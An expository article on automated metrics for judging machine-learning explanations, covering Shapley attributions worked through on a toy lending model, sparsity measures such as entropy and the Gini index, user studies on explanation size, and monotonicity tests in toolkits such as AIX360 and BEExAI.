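# Automated measures of explanation quality, and why there is no standard one

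## What is being scored when no people are involved

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into a credit score, a photograph into a label, or a question into a paragraph of text. Often people can't follow the calculation, either because it involves millions of learned numbers or because the model's owner keeps it secret. Explainable AI is research that tries to make such models understandable by producing explanations. An explanation here is any simplified account of a model or of one of its outputs.

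Researchers who invent a way of explaining models have to show that the explanations are good. They could test what people can do with the explanations, but more often they use a proxy metric, a formula that calculates a score from the explanation, and usually the model, without human participants. The meaning of the score depends on the kind of explanation and on what the formula compares it with.

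### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. If a lender's model rejects an applicant, the attribution might assign −40 points to two missed payments and +15 to a steady salary. Feature selection gives a short list of features without numbers, such as the five words in a film review that are enough for a classifier to label it negative.

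A substitute model is a small, readable model that imitates a large one. A flow chart of three questions might give nearly the same answers as a bank's neural network, either for all applicants or only for those who resemble a particular applicant. Unlike an attribution, the flow chart makes its own predictions, so a researcher can count how often it agrees with the original. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workaround for attributions, which is to keep the top-ranked features, reset the rest to a neutral value, and run the original model on the result.

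Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. For example, doctors use scoring systems in which they add a point for each of a few risk factors and look up the total. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that these systems are small enough to memorise.

A newer kind of explanation describes the parts inside a network and what each part does. For example, it might trace how some units in a language model detect an opening quotation mark and others then raise the probability of a closing one. A group of parts that does one job together is called a circuit.

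Research and practice favour different kinds of explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model put 31% under explanations based on human-style concepts, 19% under the study of network mechanisms and 18% under feature attribution. Among 34 researchers and practitioners who answered the same group's questionnaire, 70.6% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques.

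### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels, and much of the later literature uses the same division.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who would use them, doing their real work. If the users are doctors diagnosing a particular disease, the test is whether the explanations help them diagnose it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation from a human colleague would have helped.

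Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. A volunteer might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change to the input would change the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, and computes it.

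The third level is popular mostly because it avoids experiments with people, which take time, money and often the approval of an ethics board. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives cost and slowness as part of the reason user studies are rare. Formulas are also repeatable, since a second laboratory using the same explanation, model and settings gets the same number. By contrast, the review *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that human ratings of one explanation vary with the task and the raters' cultural background. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once a researcher has chosen the proxy, the rest is an optimisation problem. A training program can evaluate the formula at every step, for instance as a penalty added to the model's error, far faster than a panel of volunteers could rate explanations.

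Estimates of how rarely explanations are tested with people vary. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That is almost certainly an undercount. They read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they missed user studies that an abstract left out or described in other words. They acknowledge the imprecision but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who used a classifier to answer questions about the papers themselves, found user studies in 11% of their sample, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the model's own behaviour. The classifier matched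 human answers in 88% of a spot check of 25 items, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between them is far too wide to be explained by classifier error.

Practitioners in industry show the same preference for text explanations. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), they reported that they almost always default to automated judges for open-ended text because the work moves fast and human annotation is seldom feasible. They also doubted whether the scores reflect the quality of the explanation.

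Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the formulas used at the third level were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the class of model or the property being measured. If people have shown that they understand short rule lists, for example, it makes sense to report that a new method produces shorter ones. Much of this work skips the experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed formulas for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and call many existing metrics "mathematically precise but practically meaningless", since nobody has checked whether a better score helps anyone do anything. Their questionnaire supports a milder claim. Only 35.3% of respondents used quantitative metrics and 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, which could be because the metrics are useless or because respondents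 were unfamiliar with them.

### The missing answer key

Predictions are easy to score in principle. If a model predicts that a borrower will repay a loan, someone can later check the prediction against a record of whether the borrower did. No such record exists for explanations, which Baer and colleagues give as the reason they are hard to evaluate. Dembinsky and colleagues explain that writing down the correct explanation would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide.

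People can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "boat" and the attribution, drawn as a heat map, highlights the water instead of the hull. The attribution method may have failed, or it may have worked and the classifier has learned to recognise water. A person looking at the picture can't tell which. A heat map that highlights the hull is no more reliable, because a faulty method may have drawn it for a classifier that relies on the water. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore want to separate the question of whether an explanation is faithful from whether it is comprehensible, which people are best placed to judge. This is a better argument for formulas than cost is, but it applies only to faithfulness.

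A formula has no known correct explanation to compare against, so it measures a related property that doesn't require one, such as how short the explanation is or how much the output changes when a highlighted feature is removed. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compare this to judging how well an algorithm has clustered data when nobody knows the true groups. They attribute much of the unreliability that earlier studies found in the metrics to the lack of an outside reference. To address this, they build artificial data in which the importance of each component can be established by intervening on it.

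### Two kinds of accuracy, and two things to score

"Accurate" has two meanings in this literature. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, how well the model matches the data, from descriptive accuracy, how well the explanation matches what the model has learned. Explanation accuracy is the second kind, and either kind can be high while the other is low. If the boat classifier really does rely on water, a heat map that highlights the water explains the model accurately, even though the model is bad.

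An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica worked with an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and wrongly inferred that race was important to COMPAS itself, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Two models can give similar answers while relying on different features, and a faithfulness score that only counts matching answers would miss the difference.

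It also matters whether a score describes the model or an explanation of it. Subhash and colleagues write E(f) for the explanation of a model f, and for a directly readable model they set E(f) = f. The explanation is then perfectly faithful by construction, which leaves only the model's size, organisation and predictive accuracy to score. A separate explanation can differ greatly in size from the model. A three-item list of features is a small explanation, but the network it explains may have a billion parameters, and producing the list doesn't change the network's predictive accuracy.

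Rudin and colleagues are mainly concerned with readable models. They list constraints that might make a model easier to understand, including sparsity (it uses few features or parts), monotonicity with respect to a variable (raising that variable never moves the output in the wrong direction) and decomposability into sub-models. The list also includes reasoning from past cases, separating different kinds of information inside the model, obeying the laws of physics, preferring some variables to others, and anything else that suits the field of use. They say a complete list of interpretability metrics would be as futile as a complete list of performance metrics, because the right constraint varies with the domain. Sparsity usually helps make a model readable when the data is a table of medical records, but usually not when the data is photographs, since a classifier that used only a handful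 of pixels would be no easier to understand.

Size, monotonicity and decomposability have all also become names for scores of explanations, where they can mean something else.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Take an invented lending model with four yes/no features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: regular income (a), savings (b), no missed payments (c) and a workplace pension (d). The model computes

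$$f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab.$$

The term 2ab is an interaction, which adds 2 points only when an applicant has both regular income and savings. The formula does not use d. An applicant with all four features, written (1,1,1,1), scores 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8. The baseline, the input that represents the absence of every feature, is all zeros and scores 0. A feature attribution has to divide the 8 points among the four features.

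Feature c clearly earns 1 point and feature d earns 0, but the bonus is harder to assign because neither a nor b earns it alone. The Shapley value, a rule that game theorists devised for sharing a joint cost among players, provides a way to divide it. The method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output rises at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average rise from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

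The four features can be switched on in 24 orders, but the amount feature a adds depends only on whether b is already on. Feature a adds 3 in the 12 orders where b is still off and 5 in the other 12, where it also earns the bonus, so its average is 4. In the same way, b adds 2 in half the orders and 4 in the rest, for an average of 3. Feature c always adds 1, and d adds nothing. The attribution is (4, 3, 1, 0), which sums to 8.

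The general formula, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give it, does the same averaging by grouping together the orders in which the same set S of features comes before feature i:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

N is the set of all n features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

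Other rules for dividing the points are just as easy to state:

| How to measure a feature's contribution | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add it alone to the baseline | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Remove it alone from the full input | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first rule never counts the bonus, and the last counts it twice. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues actually use one-at-a-time removal to define the true importance of a component in their artificial data. So the correct importance scores can be in doubt even when the model has only four terms and is completely known.

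The usual argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, states that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must account for the whole output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result with the same conditions.

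Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be "absent". One can set absent features to a baseline, or average the model's output over all the records in the data that have the same values for the features that are present. On a diabetes model that used only three of its ten variables, they found that averaging gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused variables, while using a baseline gave them zero.

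The lending model is an example of this. Suppose that in the lender's records the people with regular income are exactly the people with a workplace pension, and that a, b and c are independent coin flips. The average output is then 3.5, which leaves 4.5 points to share out. The second version gives a and d about 1.08 each, b about 1.83 and c 0.5. The pension gets as much credit as the income because every applicant who has one also has the other. That is a reasonable description of the records, but faithfulness concerns the formula, and d never appears in it, so the explanation is wrong. The all-zero baseline gives d 0, which is accurate even if people with pensions repay more often and the model predicts worse because it ignores pensions.

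## Sparsity and other measures of size

Size is one of the easiest properties to score without participants. A sparse explanation mentions few features, or puts most of its weight on a few of them. Researchers usually justify preferring sparse explanations on the grounds that human attention is limited. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can itself be complex, though. The nine letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are only three items to someone who recognises the initials of the CIA, FBI and NSA. Anyone who measures size has to decide what counts as one item, and that choice can matter more than the formula.

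### Counting the parts of a model

Some measures apply to the model itself. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, use NF, the share of the available features that a model uses:

$$NF(f) = \frac{\bigl|\{\,j : \text{changing } x_j \text{ alone can change } f(x)\,\}\bigr|}{p}$$

Here p is the number of features in the data. The lending model, f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab, uses three of the four features, so its NF is 0.75. Where possible, Schneider and colleagues find NF by inspecting the trained model, for example by listing the features that a decision tree splits on. If inspection is impossible, one can change a feature's value in a sample of records and check whether the output changes, although a sample can miss an effect that occurs only in rare records.

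NF doesn't measure how much a feature matters. Adding 0.001d to the lending formula would raise NF to 1, even though no applicant's score would change by more than a thousandth of a point. Because NF is a share, adding four irrelevant columns to the lender's data would halve it from 0.75 to 0.375, even if the formula stayed the same.

Schneider and colleagues caution that a model with a low NF can still be complex. They also consider Explainable Boosting Machines more intelligible than black boxes, even though these models have the highest possible NF. An Explainable Boosting Machine adds up a learned curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features. Its training procedure visits every feature in turn, so every feature ends up with some effect on the prediction.

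The length of a rule list is the number of rules, and the depth of a tree is the largest number of questions between the start and an answer. A tree of yes/no questions with a depth of five can have 32 endpoints, so reading the whole tree can take much longer than following one decision, which takes at most five questions. Lage and colleagues point out that nobody would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as readable as one with five, but it's unclear whether designers should first reduce the number of nodes or the average length of a path.

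In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) limited a decision tree to a depth of five to keep its rules easy to compare. The tree used ten measurements of handwriting to identify which of 12 copyists had written a sample from a twelfth-century Bible. It was right 60.38% of the time, an accuracy they call relatively poor.

Depth and length also depend on how the model is written. The lending model can be a formula with four terms or a tree of depth three with eight endpoints, one for each combination of income, savings and missed payments. Both versions give every applicant the same score, so NF, which depends only on the outputs, is 0.75 for both.

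Even if nobody reads the model, a small one has a practical advantage because fewer inputs leave less room for typing errors. Rudin and colleagues note that COMPAS, a formula for predicting reoffending, could require over 130 variables, and that typing errors in those variables influence outcomes. COMPAS does not seem to be any more accurate than a very sparse tree that uses only a couple of them.

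### Measuring how concentrated an attribution is

An attribution is a list of numbers, so the simplest measure of its size is the count of non-zero entries. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use this count as their basic measure of complexity. The Shapley attribution for the lending model, (4, 3, 1, 0), has three non-zero entries. Researchers who study the inside of networks use a similar count for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal signals as a few active features.

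Most attribution methods estimate their numbers, and estimation error turns zeros into small non-zero values. An estimate of (4.00, 2.99, 1.00, 0.01) has four non-zero entries. The usual remedy is to count only the entries above a threshold. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures used in signal processing. Hurley and Rickard object that the result of thresholding depends heavily on the threshold. In the lending example, a threshold of 0.5 gives three features, a threshold of 2 gives two, and a threshold of 3.5 gives one. The count also depends on the units. If the lender reported the attributions in hundredths of a point, a threshold of 2 would give three features instead of two.

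Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, avoid the threshold by using entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. They ignore the signs of the attributions and divide each one by the total, which gives feature i a fractional contribution p<sub>i</sub>. The complexity of the explanation is then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

where d is the number of features and a feature with no weight adds nothing. For (4, 3, 1, 0) the fractions are 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, so the entropy is 0.347 + 0.368 + 0.260, or about 0.97. The minimum is 0, when one feature has all the weight, and the maximum for four features is ln 4, about 1.39, when they all have the same weight. A score of 0.97 is what an even split among about 2.65 features would give. The noisy estimate above scores 0.98, so small errors do little harm.

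Researchers still use this measure for language models. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies it to the words of a text, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same definition and the same reason for it, that people can process only so much information at once. Subhash and colleagues, however, describe entropy as convenient to compute but say it may not match how people think of complexity.

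The Gini index, which economists devised to measure inequality of wealth, treats an attribution as a population in which a few features may own most of the importance. Hurley and Rickard give the formula as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}\right)$$

where N is the number of features and c<sub>(k)</sub> is the kth smallest attribution, ignoring signs. Sorting the lending attribution gives 0, 1, 3, 4, and the calculation is

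$$G = 1 - 2\left(0 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{2.5}{4} + \frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{1.5}{4} + \frac{4}{8}\cdot\frac{0.5}{4}\right) = 0.4375.$$

A higher Gini index means a sparser explanation. The index is 0 when all features have equal weight and 1 − 1/N when one of N features has all the weight, so its maximum for four features is 0.75.

Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index because it was the only one of the fifteen measures with all six properties they wanted. For example, moving weight from a large entry to a smaller one should reduce sparsity, and multiplying every entry by the same number should leave it unchanged. These are reasonable intuitions, but they come from economics and signal processing, not from experiments on what people find easy to read. The comparison also doesn't show whether the Gini index is better than Bhatt and colleagues' entropy measure, because Hurley and Rickard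 tested a different version of Shannon entropy that used squared values.

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), Chalasani, Chen and colleagues used the Gini index to study adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered slightly to make it fail. They tested image classifiers on handwritten digits and clothing, and simpler logistic regression models on tables describing mushrooms and spam emails. Adversarial training made the attributions sparser, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

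They compared this with a standard penalty that pushes a model's weights towards zero. The penalty worked almost as well for logistic regression but considerably worse for the image networks, so sparse weights and sparse attributions need not go together in a deep network. A higher Gini index may also be due to the model rather than the attribution method, since here the model changed and the method stayed the same.

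### A sparse explanation can be false

Suppose a faulty method explains the same loan decision with (0, 0, 0, 8). It attributes the whole decision to the workplace pension, which the lending formula never uses.

| Measure | Shapley attribution (4, 3, 1, 0) | False attribution (0, 0, 0, 8) | Sparsest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini index | 0.4375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

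The false explanation gets the best possible score on all three measures. Refining the formulas would not help, because their only input is the list of attributions, and detecting an error requires comparing that list with the model. The scores also don't depend on which feature has which number, so (0, 1, 3, 4), which gives the most credit to the pension and none to income, scores the same as (4, 3, 1, 0). A researcher who picks the attribution method with the lowest entropy could easily be picking the worst one.

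Averaging explanations can make them more accurate but also make them look more complex. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the error of an average explanation is no greater than the average error of the explanations that went into it. They also give an example with two features, in which one method produces (−1, 0) and another (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features, ln 2. They propose a search that moves towards the average only in steps that reduce entropy. It guarantees an entropy no higher than that of any original explanation, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, and it leaves open how much accuracy to give up for a smaller explanation.

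Effective complexity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed, is different because calculating it requires running the model. The method ranks the features by the size of their attributions, holds the top k at their actual values and lets the others vary. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which the expected error in the output falls below a chosen tolerance ε:

$$k^* = \min\bigl\{k : \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x^*),\, f(x^*_{\text{top } k}, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr)\bigr] < \varepsilon\bigr\}$$

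The applicant's actual record is x*, the varying values are X, and ℓ is whatever measure of error the researcher prefers.

For the lending model, we can measure the error in points and set each feature that isn't fixed by a coin flip. If only income is fixed, the output is wrong by 2.5 points on average. Fixing savings as well reduces the error to 0.5, so with a tolerance of 1 point, the effective complexity of (4, 3, 1, 0) is 2. For the false explanation, fixing the pension leaves an average error of 4.5 points, and the error falls below 1 only once both income and savings are fixed too. Its effective complexity is therefore worse, at 3 or 4, depending on the order in which the three features tied at zero are fixed.

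So effective complexity can reveal a wrong ranking but not wrong amounts, because the attribution (100, 2, 1, 0) would also score 2. A generous tolerance hides even the wrong ranking, since with a tolerance of 5 points the Shapley attribution and the false one both score 1. Effective complexity combines a size measure with a faithfulness test, so a high value may mean that the model is complicated or that the explanation has ranked the features badly.

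### How the choice of features changes the score

Suppose the lender adds four more fields to the application form and the model ignores them, so the attribution becomes (4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). An applicant would still see the same three reasons, and the count and the entropy don't change, but the Gini index rises from 0.44 to 0.72. One of Hurley and Rickard's six properties is that adding zeros must increase sparsity. That makes sense for a signal, where sparsity means occupying little of the available space, but it is hard to see why a longer form should make an explanation better.

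Dividing entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1 creates a similar problem. When the list grows from four items to eight, the maximum rises from ln 4 to ln 8, so the score falls from 0.70 to 0.47. Without the division, long lists can reach higher scores than short ones. This matters in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which averages scores over texts whose lists can differ in length. The number of items in each list depends on how many explanations a different method produced for the same text.

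Researchers also choose what counts as a feature. In a photograph, it could be a single pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels. For example, an explanation of a 200 by 200 pixel picture might spread all the importance evenly over one patch of 50 by 50. If the features are 16 such patches, the explanation has one non-zero entry and an entropy of 0. If the features are pixels, it has 2,500 non-zero entries and an entropy of 7.8. The Gini index is 0.9375 in both cases, because splitting every feature into the same number of equal parts doesn't affect it. Real patches differ in size and importance varies within them, so in practice the Gini index would change too.

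Features can become simpler without becoming fewer. In their handwriting experiment, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez replaced exact measurements with a few ranges. They measured how much the simplified features still revealed about the originals using mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. It fell from 8.80 to 0.92, while the mutual information between the features and the model's predictions fell only from 0.49 to 0.41. Most of the discarded detail had little to do with the predictions. The number of features stayed at ten, so counting them would have missed the simplification.

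These difficulties are worst for images. Rudin and colleagues favour sparse models for tables but generally not for photographs, because a column such as age or number of past strokes means something by itself and a pixel doesn't. For photographs they prefer models that compare the image with past cases or that separate recognisable concepts inside the network. Even for tables, they treat sparsity as only one component of interpretability.

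Climate maps have the same difficulty. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) used complexity as one of five properties for comparing explanations of networks that predict the decade from a map of annual temperatures. Each map has 144 by 95 grid points, and earlier work had found that the important areas included the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. An explanation that highlighted a whole ocean would have many non-zero entries, even though a climate scientist could describe it in two words. Bommer and colleagues scored each method relative to a random explanation of the same map, which makes the scores easier to compare, but they are still based on grid points. The differences in complexity between methods also depended on which of two network designs they were explaining.

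### Whether people find smaller explanations easier

Lage and colleagues tested the effect of size directly. They wrote sets of rules by hand about which foods fictional aliens preferred, or which medicines suited them, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether one would still be right if the alien's circumstances changed. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept those who passed the practice questions, which left between 52 and 70 in each.

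In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the outcome of each rule had 2 or 5 terms. Each extra line added 1.17 seconds to the time for a correct answer in the medical version and 1.01 seconds in the food version. Each extra term added 2.35 and 1.57 seconds, respectively. People also rated longer rule sets as harder to use. The paper's text reports a statistically significant effect of length on time only for food, which conflicts with the much lower p-values for medicine in its results table.

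Adding a new concept slowed participants far more than adding a new line. Each new concept, such as a combination of weather and mood that recurs in the rules, added about 6 seconds. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the concept was written out in longer lines than when it was named and defined on a separate line, which is a standard way to shorten rules. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no significant effect. Defining abbreviations to reduce the number of words could therefore make the rules slower to use.

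None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this made any difficulty show up in response times instead of accuracy. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly. So the experiment is good evidence that longer rules take more time, but only weak evidence that they don't cause mistakes.

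*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a smaller model also leads to better decisions. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first experiment (1,250 participants), the model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

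People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors in their price estimates, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. If people see a formula, a smaller one does seem better than a larger one.

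Seeing the formula made people worse at catching one kind of mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't, and the number of features made no strong difference. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model's. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but not among those who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, which would mean that even a two-feature formula was distracting.

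Other studies suggest that smaller models and explanations aren't always easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite two that found larger models were sometimes more interpretable. They also cite an experiment with a recommendation system in which complete explanations helped people understand how the system worked. In a study of clinical decision support that they cite, overly detailed explanations made users trust the system more and rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

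## Monotonicity, one word for several measures

A model with few features can still be hard to follow if raising one of them sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. A model is monotone in a feature if this can't happen. Researchers who score explanations also use "monotonicity" for a group of tests, most of which compare the order of an attribution's numbers with changes in the model's output. An explanation can pass or fail these tests whether or not the model is monotone.

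### A property of the model

Schneider and colleagues call a feature's effect monotone increasing if, for any two values x<sub>j</sub> ≤ x<sub>j</sub>′ and with every other feature unchanged,

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_p) \le f(x_1,\dots,x_j',\dots,x_p).$$

For a monotone decreasing effect the inequality is reversed. Their measure, NNM, is the share of features whose effect is neither:

$$NNM(f) = \frac{\bigl|\{\,j : \text{raising } x_j \text{ can raise } f(x) \text{ and can also lower it}\,\}\bigr|}{p}$$

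In the lending model, f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab, no feature can lower the score, so NNM is 0. If the lender instead used 4a + 3b + c − 5ab, regular income would add 4 points for an applicant without savings but subtract 1 for an applicant with them. Savings would add 3 points for an applicant without regular income but subtract 2 for an applicant with it. Two of the four features would then be non-monotone, and NNM would be 0.5. NNM ignores the size of a violation, so a drop of a thousandth of a point would count just as much.

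Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, argue for monotonicity by comparison with linear models. The sign of a weight in a linear model shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the output. In other models, the direction can depend on the rest of the record. If the model is monotone, the reader knows the direction of each effect whatever the other features are, though the size can still vary. An applicant to the original lender knows that savings can only help, but has to check the income field to find out whether they add 2 points or 4.

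Monotonicity also reduces the computation needed to prove that certain features guarantee a decision. Suppose the lender approves any score of 5 or more, and someone wants to prove that income and savings guarantee approval. They can set the other features to their lowest values and run the model once. The score is 7, so no combination of the other features can lead to a rejection. With 30 other yes/no features, that one run would replace more than a billion runs. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives algorithms that compute such explanations for any monotone classifier. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes monotonicity as the most important assumption that makes logic-based explanations computable.

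A model can be built to be monotone. Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signals from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and usually passes the sum through a function that never decreases. If all the weights are positive, raising a signal can't lower any later signal. MonoNet makes the weights positive by applying the exponential function to them, with an extra rescaling step that allows decreasing effects too. It was more accurate than both a decision tree and a scoring system on three of five small datasets, so the constraint doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much.

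However, MonoNet's constraint starts at a middle layer, so the output is monotone in that layer's signals and not necessarily in the original features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez sorted the training records in a dataset about adults' incomes by the strength of one signal, and found that it was high mostly for women who had never married and low mostly for married men. A reader knows that raising the signal lowers the predicted chance of a high income, but has to guess what the signal stands for.

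An already trained model is harder to check for monotonicity. For the lending model, 32 comparisons cover every case. A model with 30 yes/no features needs about 16 billion, and a feature such as age has far more than two values. Schneider and colleagues work out NNM from the constraints imposed during training, because they think tests of a trained model always risk error and users typically treat monotonicity as a hard requirement. This method presumably counts an unconstrained feature as non-monotone even if its effect turns out to be monotone. They also warn that a constraint on one feature may not hold if that feature interacts with an unconstrained one.

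Some relationships aren't monotone, and a monotonicity constraint then makes the model wrong. Suppose fields with rainfall levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 yield 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 tonnes of wheat. A model whose predicted yield can only rise with rainfall cannot represent the drop to 0 in the flooded field at level 4.

Choosing the constraint automatically can hide the problem. *Monotonicity Constraints*, a software guide from H2O.ai, describes a program that uses the correlation between a feature and the target to assign a rising effect, a falling effect or no constraint. A notebook on credit card defaults by Patrick Hall and the H2O.ai team also uses correlation to choose the direction. If the wheat data had no fields at level 4, the correlation between rainfall and yield would be about 0.75, which would suggest a rising effect. The best-fitting rising curve would predict 3.5 tonnes at level 3,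 so it would have to predict at least that much for the flooded field, which yields nothing. The model would still have a perfect NNM of 0.

### Tests of an attribution

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in AI Explainability 360, IBM's explainability toolkit. The test starts from the baseline input and switches only the features with positive attributions to their actual values, one at a time, from least to most important. It records the probability of the chosen class after each switch, and the attribution passes if that probability keeps rising.

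The Shapley attribution for the lending model, (4, 3, 1, 0), passes this test if we use the score in place of a probability. Adding the pension, the payment record, savings and income in that order gives outputs of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8, which never fall. The published description would skip the pension because its attribution is zero, but that doesn't change the result. Each explanation either passes or fails, and another toolkit, trustML, averages the results over many cases to get a score.

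The documentation for the AIX360 toolkit describes adding every feature, not only those with positive attributions. Adding a feature that counts against the applicant, such as a missed payment, lowers the score, so a correct attribution that includes one would fail the monotonicity test.

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark for explanations of tabular models, uses a stricter test. It adds features starting with the most important and records how much the output changes at each step. I will call this change the gain.

 

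In a good explanation, each gain is no larger than the one before. The score is the share of neighbouring pairs for which this holds. For the lending model, the gains are 3 points for income, 4 for savings, 1 for the payment record and 0 for the pension. The increase from 3 to 4 violates the rule, so the score is 2/3, and an attribution that passed the first test fails this one.

That is the test as Sithakoul and colleagues explain it in words. Their formula is different:

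$$m = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,|\delta_i| \le |\delta_{i+1}|\,\bigr]$$

D is the number of features, δ<sub>i</sub> is the gain at each step, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With the most important feature first, growing gains raise the score, and the same attribution scores 1/3. The comments in the BEExAI source code describe a third version, in which the least important feature is added first and the gains should grow. The gains are then 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the score is 1. On a dataset of diamond prices, Sithakoul and colleagues report monotonicity scores from 0.70 to 0.975 for six ways of explaining a neural network. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing which version the program ran.

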